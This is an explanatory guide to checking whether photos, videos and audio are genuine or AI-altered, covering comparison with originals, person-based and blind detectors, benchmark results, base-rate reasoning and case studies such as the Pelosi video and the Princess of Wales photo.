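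The pictures can also help show which file came first. A file that shows more of the scene around the edges can't be a plain enlargement of the cropped one, and the sharper file is usually the earlier. Both clues are weaker now that AI tools can extend a picture past its borders and generate fine detail.

### When the comparison misleads

Someone who plants a false original will often make sure the checker finds it, for instance by sending it in with an explanation. The checker should look for a copy of the picture from a source unconnected to the sender and compare all three files. If the independent copy matches the suspect file, the supposed original is the fake.

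A real but already edited file is harder to notice. Suppose a photographer's picture shows a crowd with a police van, an activist removes the van, and a stranger later adds a flag to the activist's version. A checker who compares the last picture with the activist's will find the flag and may declare everything else genuine. The checker can safely conclude only that the flag was added after the activist's version. Only an earlier copy, another person's photograph of the scene or the camera file would reveal the missing van.

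AI upscaling causes the opposite error. The software enlarges small, blurry pictures and fills in plausible texture, and people often use it just to make a picture clearer. The difference map then shows changes in every face and brick, and a detector may report signs of AI. The checker can test for this by shrinking both pictures to roughly the size of the blurry copy. This removes most of the invented texture but leaves an added person or a moved object visible.

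An upscaled copy of a real photograph can still mislead, because the software may turn an unreadable number plate into clear but false digits or change a face enough to suggest somebody else. A fair verdict would be "a real photograph, enlarged with AI, in which fine details are unreliable". Calling it fake would wrongly imply that the event never happened.

Shrinking and compressing a picture can also hide small edits. If an app shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width, a digit 12 pixels wide on a distant sign becomes 3 pixels wide, and compression may then make an unedited 3 look like an 8. The checker can't tell from that copy whether someone changed the digit, however good the original is. If no better copy turns up, the report should say that the comparison found no changes above a certain size, not that the two pictures are identical.

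## Testing a file when no original is found

A checker who can't find the original may still have genuine recordings of the person in the suspect file. Comparing the file with those recordings falls between comparison with an original and blind detection, because it uses genuine material but can't reveal which words or frames changed. If the file shows an unknown person or an empty street, the checker can use only a blind detector.

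### Comparing a person with known recordings

The simplest test checks whether the face belongs to the person it is supposed to show. *Enabling Users to Falsify Deepfake Attacks* (Reiss, Cavia and Hoshen, 2025) describes a method called FACTOR, which uses an ordinary face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers called a descriptor. FACTOR's score is the cosine similarity between the suspect face's descriptor and the closest descriptor from the reference pictures. The score is 1 when the two descriptors point in exactly the same direction. If descriptors had only two numbers, a reference of (3, 4) and a suspect of (4, 3) would score 0.96, while a suspect of (5, 0) would score 0.60. A low score suggests a face swap, because swapping programs copy a person's features imperfectly.

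FACTOR's AUC was between 96.3% and 99.7% on three collections of face-swapped videos. Eight blind detectors trained on a different collection scored at most 81.6% on any of the three. A single reference photo worked almost as well as a full set, so most people with a few pictures online could use the method to dispute a face swap.

Those collections date from 2019 and 2020, and Reiss and colleagues accept that they would have to re-evaluate FACTOR once generators copy identities better. Because a face score can't catch lip-syncs, they also measure how well the lips match the sound at each moment and use a near-worst value as the clip's score. That version had an average AUC of 97.4% on fake videos from a 2021 collection. It is a blind detector, since it needs no recordings of the person.

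The software in *MOTIF* measures how a face moves as well as its shape:

1. It fits a 3D model of a face to each frame and records 150 numbers, which describe the face's shape, its expression, and the angle and position of the head.
2. A network turns each three-second stretch into a descriptor. The developers trained it on genuine videos of thousands of people, so that one person's descriptors are similar across different videos. They used no fakes.
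3. A second network does the same for the lips alone, using 968 points on their surface.
4. The software compares the suspect video's descriptors with those of the reference videos and keeps the best match. It gives most weight to features that hardly vary across the person's genuine videos.
5. It scores each reference video against the others to find out how much genuine videos of this person differ, and uses the result as a scale.

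For example, if a minister's genuine videos average 0.80 on one of the two networks with a standard deviation of 0.05, a suspect video that scores 0.65 is three standard deviations below that average. The final score is the average of the results for the whole face and for the lips.

Across four collections of fakes, MOTIF had a mean AUC of 90.8%, compared with 95.2% for LipForensics, the best blind detector in the same test. But after heavy compression to imitate video platforms, LipForensics fell to 70.4% and MOTIF to 86.2%. Compression destroys the fine traces that most blind detectors need but leaves the geometry of the face, which is a good reason to prefer person-based methods for copies from social media.

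MOTIF scored 97.2% on lip-syncs in one collection and 63.7% in another, although the same program, Wav2Lip, had made both sets. It does not analyze sound, so a cloned voice over genuine pictures would not affect its score.

*Referee* uses sound and pictures. One network summarises the speaker's identity in the suspect clip and in a three-second reference clip, and a second checks the two summaries for mismatches. The software then combines the result with a check of whether the lips and sound are synchronised. Its AUC on KoDF, a collection of Korean deepfakes, was 99.4%.

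That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only 100 genuine and 100 fake videos, and a detector that used no reference scored 99.2% on the same collection. The videos form 10,000 pairs of one genuine and one fake, and the gap between the two scores amounts to about 20 of those pairs. On FaceForensics++, an older collection made up mostly of face swaps and altered expressions, Referee scored 79.8%, slightly behind an earlier reference-based method. In a test on fakes of the kind Referee had trained on, removing the reference's identity features lowered its AUC only from 99.7% to 99.3%, so in that test, at least, most of the evidence came from the suspect clip itself.

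The papers on all three methods report AUC, but a checker can't tell from AUC what score should count as suspicious for a particular person. The MOTIF paper also reports accuracy, but at the best threshold for each person, and finding that threshold requires known fakes of that person. A checker can reduce this problem by scoring several genuine videos of the person from similar settings, including old ones and ones where the person is tired or ill. If some of those score as low as the suspect video, its low score is weak evidence that it is fake.

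### What blind detectors look for

Some blind tests check a photo for traces of the camera that took it. Every sensor has pixels that are slightly more or less sensitive than their neighbours. If one pixel reads 101 where it should read 100, random noise of about 3 levels hides the error in a single photo, but averaging 50 photos reduces the noise to about 0.4 and the error stands out. The pattern of such errors can identify the camera, and a region without the pattern may have come from another picture. The investigator needs other photos from the same camera, so the test is more useful for photos from a seized phone than for an anonymous post. Resizing, heavy compression and a phone's own processing all weaken the pattern.

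Compression leaves a different trace. JPEG files store a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If a forger pastes in an object from another JPEG, the object's old blocks line up with the new ones in only one of 64 possible positions. Software can look for the misaligned grid, but little of it survives if an app later shrinks the picture and saves it again. A misaligned grid is evidence of editing, and a wholly generated picture won't have one.

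Generators leave traces too. Many build a small version of a picture and then enlarge it, which can produce faint, regular patterns. A program can expose these by subtracting a smoothed copy of the picture and measuring how strongly the remainder repeats at each spacing. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three families with different traces: older image generators, newer ones based on diffusion, and face-swapping programs.

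Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, measured these patterns in political pictures and videos from social media. The fakes differed substantially from fakes made in laboratories. The genuine files also differed from those in laboratory collections, partly because social media platforms had compressed and shrunk them. A detector trained on laboratory files may therefore misjudge both fake and genuine files from social media.

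Most current detectors are neural networks that learn clues from examples, and some of those clues have nothing to do with generation. If all the fakes in the training set are PNG files and all the genuine photos are JPEGs, a network can get a perfect score just by recognising JPEG compression, but it will then mistake fakes saved as JPEGs for genuine photos.

### A ceiling on blind detection

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on how well any blind detector can work in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). The proof uses nothing specific to text, so the limit also applies to pictures and sound.

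How well a detector can tell genuine files from generated ones without an original depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. For any set of possible files, there is some chance that a genuine file falls in the set and some chance that a generated one does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

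The files that a detector flags are one such set, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Applying this at every threshold and adding up the area under the curve gives the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 95% |

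If generators ever reproduce the distribution of genuine files exactly, no blind detector will do better than chance. The bound can't be used to estimate how close today's generators are, because nobody can measure TV directly for something as varied as photographs. Low scores from existing detectors don't establish that TV is small, because a better detector might find differences that they miss. A high score does set a minimum for TV. For example, an AUC of 90% is possible only if TV is at least 0.55 for the files in that test.

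Compressing genuine and generated files in the same way can lower the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions but never raise it, so no detector can do better on the compressed copies than the best possible detector could on the files before compression.

Longer recordings help the detector, just as more tosses make it easier to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. With one toss, the total variation distance (TV) between the two coins' outcomes is only 0.1, and the highest possible AUC is 59.5%. With 100 tosses, TV is nearly 0.7 and the highest possible AUC is about 95%. The gain from a longer clip will be smaller, because video frames resemble each other far more than separate tosses do.

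The bound doesn't limit comparison with an original, which uses information from outside the file. It doesn't rule out watermark checks either, because a watermark is a difference that the generator's owner adds on purpose.

### Tests on fakes from social media

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected 2,036 videos, 1,820 sound recordings and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The researchers tested open-source detectors on this collection and on those the detectors' developers had used, along with 22 commercial models.

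| | Open-source AUC, developers' collections | Open-source AUC, 2024 collection | Best commercial model, AUC | Best commercial model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 87–96% | 50–63% | 79% | 78% |
| Sound | 99–100% | 43–58% | 93% | 89% |
| Images | 94–99% | 52–56% | 90% | 82% |

The paper's summary gives average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for sound and 45% for images. The detailed results support the figures for sound and images, but the fall for video works out at about 41%, which still leaves the detectors nearly useless on video.

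Chandra and colleagues labelled the files partly by finding originals. They ran reverse image searches, looked up quotations, and compared clips with full-length videos. When that failed, they relied on visible or audible signs, and they left out files they couldn't classify. The test therefore provides little evidence about the most difficult files, where a checker would most want a detector.

The labeling method probably also makes the audio detectors look more accurate than they are. If the researchers found no source for a recording, they called it fake only when it had audible signs of generation and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. If those detectors missed a cloned voice, the researchers would usually have labeled it "unknown" and excluded it from the test.

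Retraining the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection raised the best AUC on the remainder to 92% for sound, 82% for video and 73% for images. Much of their earlier failure therefore came from outdated training data. But both parts of the collection date from the same year, so the improvement may not carry over to later generators.

Some features of a file made errors more likely even after retraining. Accuracy was 18% lower on audio with background music, which forgers often add. It was 17% lower on videos where only some of the faces were fake, and 9% lower on images with text.

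Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents, most of them American. The best academic detectors had an AUC of 74.8% on images and 73.7% on videos. Four commercial tools scored between 94% and 96% on images, but the best commercial result on video was 78.0%, from Hive. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored all the commercial tools, with 96.6% on images and 85.3% on videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots such as GPT-5 benefited from searching online, in which case their scores don't measure blind detection alone.

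The study's definition of a fake may have lowered the detectors' scores. It included Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons, but the researchers asked the chatbots how likely it was that AI had generated each file. A chatbot could therefore be marked wrong for correctly rating a Photoshop edit as unlikely to be AI-generated.

The paper also seems to miscount the genuine images, which affects the false positive rate. It lists 18, but one model got about 32 of the 232 images wrong without missing any fakes, so there must be at least about 32 genuine images. Even with 32, misclassifying one more genuine image raises the false positive rate by about three percentage points. With that count, a program that called every image fake would be right about 86% of the time, and only four of the nine commercial tools did better.

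### Thresholds that don't travel

A detector can rank files well and still classify them poorly if its threshold is badly set. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 models on 100 images they had chosen to be difficult, 79 of them fake. Most of the images were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The table shows seven of the models, each at its standard threshold.

| Detector | Type | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
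|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 97.9% | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 92.3% | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 90.0% | 30.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 89.0% | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open-source | 86.6% | 35.4% | 2 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Chatbot | 79.1% | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| dima806_ai_vs_real | Open-source | 65.5% | 100% | 19 of 21 |

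Hive had a higher AUC than Reality Defender but detected far fewer fakes. Its threshold was too high for these images, and it would presumably have detected more with a lower one. The last model in the table had the third-highest accuracy of the 36, at 81%, but only because it labeled nearly everything fake in a test that was mostly fakes.

Hive caught about 81% of the fakes in the study of political images but 30% in the study of difficult images. Its AUC was 94.5% on the political images and only a little lower on the difficult ones. Hive may have changed its software between the tests, but a change in the type of image could easily produce this gap in detection. A newsroom that relied on the first result would have expected to miss one fake in five and could have missed more than two in three.

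Because the study included only 21 genuine images, a detector that raised no false alarms could still have an actual false positive rate as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The study is much more useful for identifying bad thresholds than for ranking the leading products.

### Tests on damaged files and new generators

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for detecting fake faces in damaged images. The organisers made the fakes with face-swapping and similar programs, then added noise, blur, compression, colour changes and faint overlays. The 337 participants had 24 hours to run their software on 1,000 unlabelled images. The organisers then tested the leading entries on a second, unseen set with one extra type of fake and two extra types of damage.

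The winner scored 92.2% on the first set and 91.7% on the second. The seven teams that took both tests averaged 87.8% and 84.0%, so a modest change in the material lowered their average by nearly four points. One team's score fell from 84.2% to 76.2%. The winner adapted a large general-purpose vision network and trained it on images at random sizes. The contest had no wholly generated pictures. A separate contest, the *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), covered those, using more than 250,000 images. Its organisers concluded that performance had improved a lot but that the problem remained unsolved.

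Detectors do worse in tests on new generators. Shykula and colleagues built DF26 from 271 genuine clips of people speaking and 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. They based each text prompt on a genuine clip so that the two sets would have similar speakers and settings, and they filtered out clips with captions or logos. They then tested nine research detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset from 2019.

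The nine detectors had AUCs between 75.6% and 94.3% on a recent collection of face fakes, but between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26. Shykula and colleagues broke down the results for two detectors that analyse movement, which scored only 34.5% and 48.3% on clips from commercial generators. An AUC below 50% means a detector tended to rate the generated clips as more genuine than the real ones.

This is strong evidence against using a face-swap detector on wholly generated video. It is weaker evidence about blind detection in general, because the detectors were trained on a different kind of fake and the comparison included no commercial products. A detector trained on the seven generators would probably have done much better, until new generators came out. *AIGI-26* (2026), a newer image benchmark, similarly argues that a test score reflects the generators that existed when the test was built.

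### Fakes that have been online for a while

A picture often gets harder to test as it spreads, because people crop it, screenshot it and send it through apps that compress it. Karageorgiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, found that most detectors did worse on AI-generated images that had been online for longer.

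Lin and colleagues saw little change when they compressed, blurred or rotated their political files. Those files came from social media, so they had probably already lost most of the traces that further processing would destroy.

As a remedy, Karageorgiou and colleagues tested searching for earlier copies of the picture and reusing the detector's scores on them. For example, a detector might give a picture 0.92 when somebody first posts it and 0.35 after a month of reposts. If a platform stored the first score with a fingerprint of the picture, near-duplicate matching could retrieve that score even if the first post had disappeared.

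Running a detector on an earlier copy works best for wholly generated pictures, where every earlier copy is also synthetic. If the suspect picture is an edited photograph, the closest earlier match may be the genuine original, and its low score would lead a checker to wrongly accept the fake. As with labels for known fakes, a person should compare the two pictures first.

Checkers can do much the same by hand if they test the best copy they can find, as they would for a watermark.

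### How many flagged files are fake

As with matches in a large collection, the share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common fakes are among the files tested. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 uploads, 1% of them fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. The detector will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine files, so about 15% of its flags will be right.

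| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged files, about 15%, are fake. If the platform removed every flagged file, it would delete more than five genuine files for each fake.

A flag is more likely to be right for a fact-checker, because people mostly send in files that already look suspicious. In the collection by Chandra and colleagues, 39% of the images were fake. At that share, 92% of the files the same detector flags would be fake.

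This calculation is easier with odds. The detector flags fakes 18 times as often as genuine files (90% divided by 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a 15% probability, and even odds become 18 to 1, or 95%. Neural Defend's results on the difficult images imply a multiplier of about 7, because it wrongly flagged 3 of 21 genuine images. With that multiplier, if 1% of uploads were fake, 6.5% of flagged files would be fake.

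A clean result from a detector that misses most fakes is weak evidence, for the same reason that a missing watermark is.

When a second detector agrees with the first, multiplying the odds again is valid only if the two make unrelated errors. Many detectors are trained on the same datasets and fail on the same files. Agreement between different kinds of tests, such as a person-based comparison and an audio test, is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two image classifiers.

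### Reporting a detector's score

A score of 0.87 doesn't mean that a file has an 87% chance of being fake. It is a position on the detector's own scale, and the share of fakes among files with that score changes with the material. Lin and colleagues note that ordinary users rarely have the labelled examples they would need to adjust a threshold, so the published report has to supply the context. It should cover these points:

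- **The tool and the date.** Companies update their detectors, and a later test may give a different result.
- **The copy.** The report should say where the tested file came from, whether a better copy exists, and what its hash is.
- **The threshold and known error rates.** The error rates should come from similar files. If nobody has measured them for, say, compressed Hindi speech, the report should say that.
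- **What the tool can examine.** Incode's detector rejects pictures in which it finds no face, and a rejection is not a finding that the picture is genuine.
- **Every tool the checker ran.** If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine files and their errors are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine file. Publishing only that result would be badly misleading.

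For a video with no original and mixed results, a fair summary might read: "We found no earlier version of this video. One detector flagged the sound and two did not flag the pictures. We don't know how often these tools are wrong on copies this compressed, so we can't say whether the video is genuine."

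## Cases and the evidence that settled them

Inconclusive verdicts rarely make headlines, so the best-documented cases are mostly ones that somebody settled. The ten main cases below date from 2019 to 2026, and half come from one American fact-checking site. They fall into four groups, depending on whether an original existed, who had it, and whether the disputed file was fake.

### Originals that checkers found

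On 8 September 2026 a Bluesky user posted what they called the "photo of the decade". In it, a microphone seemed to cast a moustache-shaped shadow on the upper lip of Alice Weidel, who leads the far-right German party AfD. Thompson (2026), in *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel*, traced the picture to an online gallery of photos from the party's 2016 congress in Stuttgart, where the original shows the microphone without the shadow.

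A YouTube video of the congress confirms the occasion, showing Weidel at the same table with the same name card and bottles. The shadow is absent from the video too, but this is weaker evidence than the gallery photo because Weidel could have leaned into the microphone's shadow at some other moment.

Thompson also found the altered version in a Reddit post from August 2021, so it had circulated for at least five years while the original was in a public gallery. Thompson mentions no detector, and one might not have helped, because few people had AI image editors in 2021 and somebody could easily have painted the shadow by hand.

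An altered photo of Natalie Harp, an aide to President Trump, took about a day to expose. The picture, posted on X on 13 September 2026, showed her with very long teeth and bare gums. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Natalie Harp Smiling With Prominent Teeth And Gums* (2026) describes a reverse image search that led to a photo from a trip to Ireland the day before the post. The Daily Beast had published that photo on the day of the post. Laying one picture over the other showed that someone had redrawn the mouth and slightly moved the chin and the bottom of the nose to make room.

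Hive's detector rated the altered file 99.9% likely to be AI-generated, and OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark in it. Neither result could have shown what was wrong with the picture. Hive's figure, read alone, suggests that software generated the whole image, but the dress and most of the face came from a camera. The watermark could equally have come from a harmless edit, as it did in Ro Khanna's photo.

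Harp had already appeared in another altered photo that summer. It showed her beside an army officer with the "nuclear football", the briefcase that gives a US president access to the nuclear arsenal. Malashenko (2026), in *ALTERED Photo Shows Army Officer With 'Nuclear Football' Chained To 'Diaper Bag'*, found the original in a Daily Mail article from April 2024. In it, the person beside Harp was another aide, Margo Martin, and the two were carrying one bag between them. Two detectors put the chance of AI editing at 87% and 99%. The post dates from 1 July and the detector screenshots from 29 July. The four-week gap probably reflects when Malashenko took up the claim, since the original had been online for two years.

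On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at a conference in Washington. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of the speech, slowed without AI so that she seemed to slur her words. C-SPAN, a network that films US politics, had the original recording. On 23 May, The Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* (2019) reported that the clip began 6 minutes and 2 seconds into C-SPAN's video and ran at about 75% of its speed.

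A three-minute clip slowed to 75 percent speed contains only 2 minutes and 15 seconds of the original speech. Slowing a voice that much also lowers its pitch by about five semitones, which many listeners would notice. The Washington Post found signs that someone had changed the pitch as well, possibly to make the voice sound natural.

Slowing a video can also leave duplicate frames. If a clip recorded at 30 frames a second is slowed to last a third longer and still plays at that rate, about one frame in four must be a repeat. Valverde (2019), in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, quotes Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, who found duplicate frames whose number and placement were unlikely in an original. Stamm could have found these in the Facebook file alone, but Valverde had sent the experts both versions, so their findings don't count as blind detection.

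The experts disagreed about intent, at least in emphasis. Valverde's experts said it was harder to prove that someone had slowed the video on purpose, because poor streaming or encoding can also distort a recording. Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at Berkeley, told the Post there was "no question" that someone had slowed it to alter Pelosi's voice. Farid seems right, because a streaming fault might repeat frames but would be unlikely to slow a speech by a steady 25 percent and then correct the pitch. Journalists at the Associated Press (2019) compared the two versions side by side and also concluded that the clip was slowed. Colleagues who had followed the speech live said Pelosi had been coherent throughout.

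The answer came within a day, but by then the Politics WatchDog clip had 1.4 million views, and a day later it had at least 2.4 million.

The US government published both the original and an altered version of a photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. At 10:21 a.m. on 22 January 2026, the X account of Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. At 10:54 the White House posted a version that showed her with her mouth open and tears on her cheeks, and did not disclose the change.

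Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest*, laid one posted picture of the arrest over the other. The background and the arresting officer's body matched, as did the pixelated blur over the officer's face. Cameras don't normally produce such a blur, so both pictures must come from the same blurred file rather than from two frames taken a second apart.

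The posting times don't quite prove which version came first, since somebody could in theory have started with a tearful photo and calmed the face for Noem's post. The White House's reply removed most of the remaining doubt. Thompson asked whether it had altered the photo. Less than five hours after the altered version went up, a deputy communications director replied with a post that said "The memes will continue" and did not deny the alteration. The Associated Press (2026) also described Noem's version as the original. Thompson cites no detector, and the White House could have disputed a detector score far more easily than a photo from a cabinet member's account.

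Another case shows why the source of a supposed original matters. On 25 July 2026 an X user posted two portraits of Donald Trump side by side, one wrinkled and one with unnaturally smooth skin, captioned "Getty photo vs. what the White House releases". According to Lead Stories' *Image Comparison Does NOT Show Real Photos Of Trump* (2026), both were edited versions of a Reuters photo from three days earlier. Anyone who trusted the wrinkled one as the original would have concluded that the White House had smoothed the president's face.

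The checkers also looked for the smooth version in three search engines and in the White House's gallery from the same event. They found no link to the White House, which doesn't prove that the White House never released the picture. But the Reuters photo is enough to refute the post, because the comparison depended on one of the two pictures being real.

### Originals that one party kept

At 9 a.m. on 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace published a photo of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had undergone abdominal surgery in January and hadn't appeared in public since Christmas. The palace meant the photo to calm speculation about her health. The photo had almost 50 million views on X by the end of the day (Melley, 2024, *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo*). By early evening AP, Getty, Reuters and AFP had all withdrawn it.

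The agencies had no original to compare the photo with. Their editors saw that the left hand of Princess Charlotte, Catherine's daughter, didn't line up with her sleeve. AP's rules allow cropping and minor toning but forbid even the removal of red eye, so its editors only had to establish that someone had manipulated the photo, not what it had looked like before. A careful look at the file was enough for that. A fact-checker has to establish more when a reader asks what really happened.

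Catherine apologised the next day and said she had been experimenting with editing. *Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo* (Melley and Lawless, 2024) reports that the palace refused to release the unedited photo, so the extent of the edit is still unclear. Cole Whitecotton, a media forensics researcher interviewed in *Princess Kate's altered photo* (Putterman, 2024), thought someone had probably combined several photos with ordinary editing software. The experts agreed that the photo didn't look AI-generated. If Whitecotton is right, there is no single original, and the palace would have to release a set of frames to show what changed.

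The metadata supported the admission. BBC News' *How might have Kate's photo been altered?* found that somebody had saved the file twice in Adobe Photoshop, on the evening of 8 March and the morning of 9 March. The copy Reuters distributed contained no record of either save, so an investigator with only that copy would have missed them.

The refusal made the palace less credible. Good Morning America's *Kate Middleton photo fallout* reports that Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, said the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source. The palace could have protected the family's privacy and still answered the question by letting one agency inspect the camera files in confidence.

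On a Sunday evening at the end of June 2025, the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photo of drugs that its officers had seized. Commenters pointed out that the writing on the packaging was gibberish. The department had the original photo but at first didn't look at it. According to Reed's *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs*, the department insisted shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday that the photo was real, on the grounds that illegal drugs often come in packaging with nonsense text. At 12:50 p.m. it admitted that the photo was altered and published the original.

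According to Womack's *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*, the department changed its mind after the officer showed Captain Steven Goldberg the original and they saw that the pictures differed. The officer had asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge, but the software had also redrawn much of the rest. The text on the real packaging was in English, and some objects in the original were missing from the edited version.

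The commenters were right about the gibberish, but an outsider would have struggled to refute the department's plausible explanation from the posted file alone. Neither Reed nor Womack mentions a detector, though a positive result from one might have prompted the police to look at the original sooner. The case was also easier to settle because nobody had meant to deceive. A department that had doctored the photo on purpose would have had good reason to withhold the original, as the palace did for its own reasons.

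In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, the defence disclosed that it had used AI to enhance a video. Joshua Puloka was on trial for killing three people in 2021 outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, and argued self-defence. The court had already admitted a bystander's phone video showing about ten seconds of the shooting. The defence also wanted the jury to see a sharper version, which its expert had made with Topaz Video AI, a program that enlarges and sharpens footage.

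The state's analyst compared the enhanced video with the original. The enhanced version had 16 times as many pixels, contained information that wasn't in the original, and changed the shapes and colours of objects, according to *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The software would therefore have estimated about 15 of every 16 pixels. In a self-defence case, a few invented pixels could determine whether a hand seems to hold a gun.

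Judge Leroy McCullough barred the enhanced video on 29 March 2024 (*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Criminal Legal News). He didn't have to decide which details were false, because Washington's *Frye* standard requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted by experts in the field, and the defence couldn't show that forensic video analysts accepted this one. The defence's expert didn't know what footage the developers had trained the software on. McCullough also found that the enhanced video did not reliably show what had happened, and that arguing about the software risked becoming a trial within the trial.

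Both sides then used the original video, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. A jury convicted Puloka on 2 May, and Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder* covers the sentence. Because the bystander's phone video was available, the jury lost no footage when the judge excluded the enhanced version. If only the enhanced version had survived, the judge would have had to admit unreliable footage or leave the jury with none.

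### Pictures with no original

On 5 September 2026 an X user posted a picture of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Malashenko (2026), in *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein*, looked at copies that people had posted in July. Google's Gemini chatbot found a SynthID watermark in one of them.

The July copies also displayed a case number and a document number, as if the picture came from official files. Malashenko searched for both in the nearly 3.5 million pages about Epstein that the US Justice Department has published, and neither appeared. A search for Merz's name returned one document, which recorded only that he had attended an international forum in 2008.

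The watermark is the strongest evidence, and the numbers make it less likely that the picture was only an edited real photo. A forger adds an official-looking number to make a picture credible, but this also gives a checker something exact to look up. A text search can miss a badly scanned page, but it would be unlikely to miss both numbers.

The claimed setting was weaker evidence, because Merz could have attended a BlackRock event without working there. The July posts placed the scene at an investor event that the asset manager held in New York in June 2014, and Merz didn't join the company until 2016. Malashenko finished the search three days after the September post and about two months after the earliest copies, and reports no detector score.

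An older fake of Merz and Epstein did have an original, a real photo of Epstein with Donald Trump. Someone had replaced Trump's face with Merz's, and comparing the two pictures was enough to expose the fake. A checker who knew only the older fake might have spent hours looking for an original of the newer one.

The case against a picture of an airport security agent in a face-covering veil came closer to depending on a detector score. The picture appeared on X on 30 November 2026, and two days later Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) reported in its opening paragraph that Hive rated it 99.2% likely to be AI-generated. The checkers also noticed that a sign in the hall read "Welcome to United States of America", without "the", and that the patch on the agent's shoulder was illegible. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark,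 which is much better evidence than the score or these errors. Without the watermark, the case would have been weaker than 99.2% suggests, because the test by Deshmukh and colleagues had too few genuine pictures to show how often Hive wrongly flags them as AI-generated.

A watermark can show that an image is synthetic without showing whether the event it depicts happened. After looting in Paris on 17 October 2026, an image spread of a couple in their underwear beside masked rioters, supposedly after a robbery. Lead Stories examined an X post of the image in *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), published the day after the post. Google's and OpenAI's detection tools had both found the watermark. The robbery story came from the journalist Dominique Rizet, who had said on the French channel BFMTV that he had read a police message about such an attack on a couple aged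 80. Lead Stories couldn't confirm the attack, so it called the image fake and the incident unconfirmed rather than calling the robbery a hoax.

One post in September 2026 needed both comparison and a watermark check. It paired a photo of Melania Trump with a supposed photo of the former Olympic athlete Caitlyn Jenner to claim that they looked alike. Lead Stories' *FAKE Caitlyn Jenner Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison* (2026) traced the Melania Trump half to a Reuters photo from January 2025. The first Google Lens search missed it, but some results showed more of the surrounding scene, and searching again from those led to the photo. Layering the two pictures in Photoshop showed that someone had cropped and slightly blurred the copy and strengthened its colours, but hadn't significantly changed her face.

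The first search found no source for either half of the image, although one half was genuine. The search for the Jenner half led only to social media posts, and a watermark showed that it was made with OpenAI's tools.

### Genuine media that people called fake

After Spain won the football World Cup in July 2026, the Spanish federation posted a photo of the players celebrating with the trophy. An X user claimed that Spain had edited Donald Trump out of it, in a post that drew more than 11 million views. The German broadcaster DW rejected the claim in *Trump wasn't edited out of Spain World Cup photo* (2026), published on 21 July, two days after the final.

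DW found the same photo at the agency Picture Alliance, but an agency can unknowingly distribute an edited picture. A Reuters photo of the same moment, taken from a higher angle, shows Trump and the FIFA president, Gianni Infantino, standing to the side of the team. If someone had edited Trump out from among the players, the Reuters photo would show him there. Videos of the ceremony also show Trump moving to the right of the podium and Infantino hurrying over to him, apparently to ask him to give the players space.

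The claim had some basis because, according to DW, someone had cropped the photo slightly, which removed the two men. DW's verdict therefore depends on treating a crop as framing, not editing. News agencies make the same distinction, and a viewer who only wants to know whether Trump was near the team can look at the Reuters picture.

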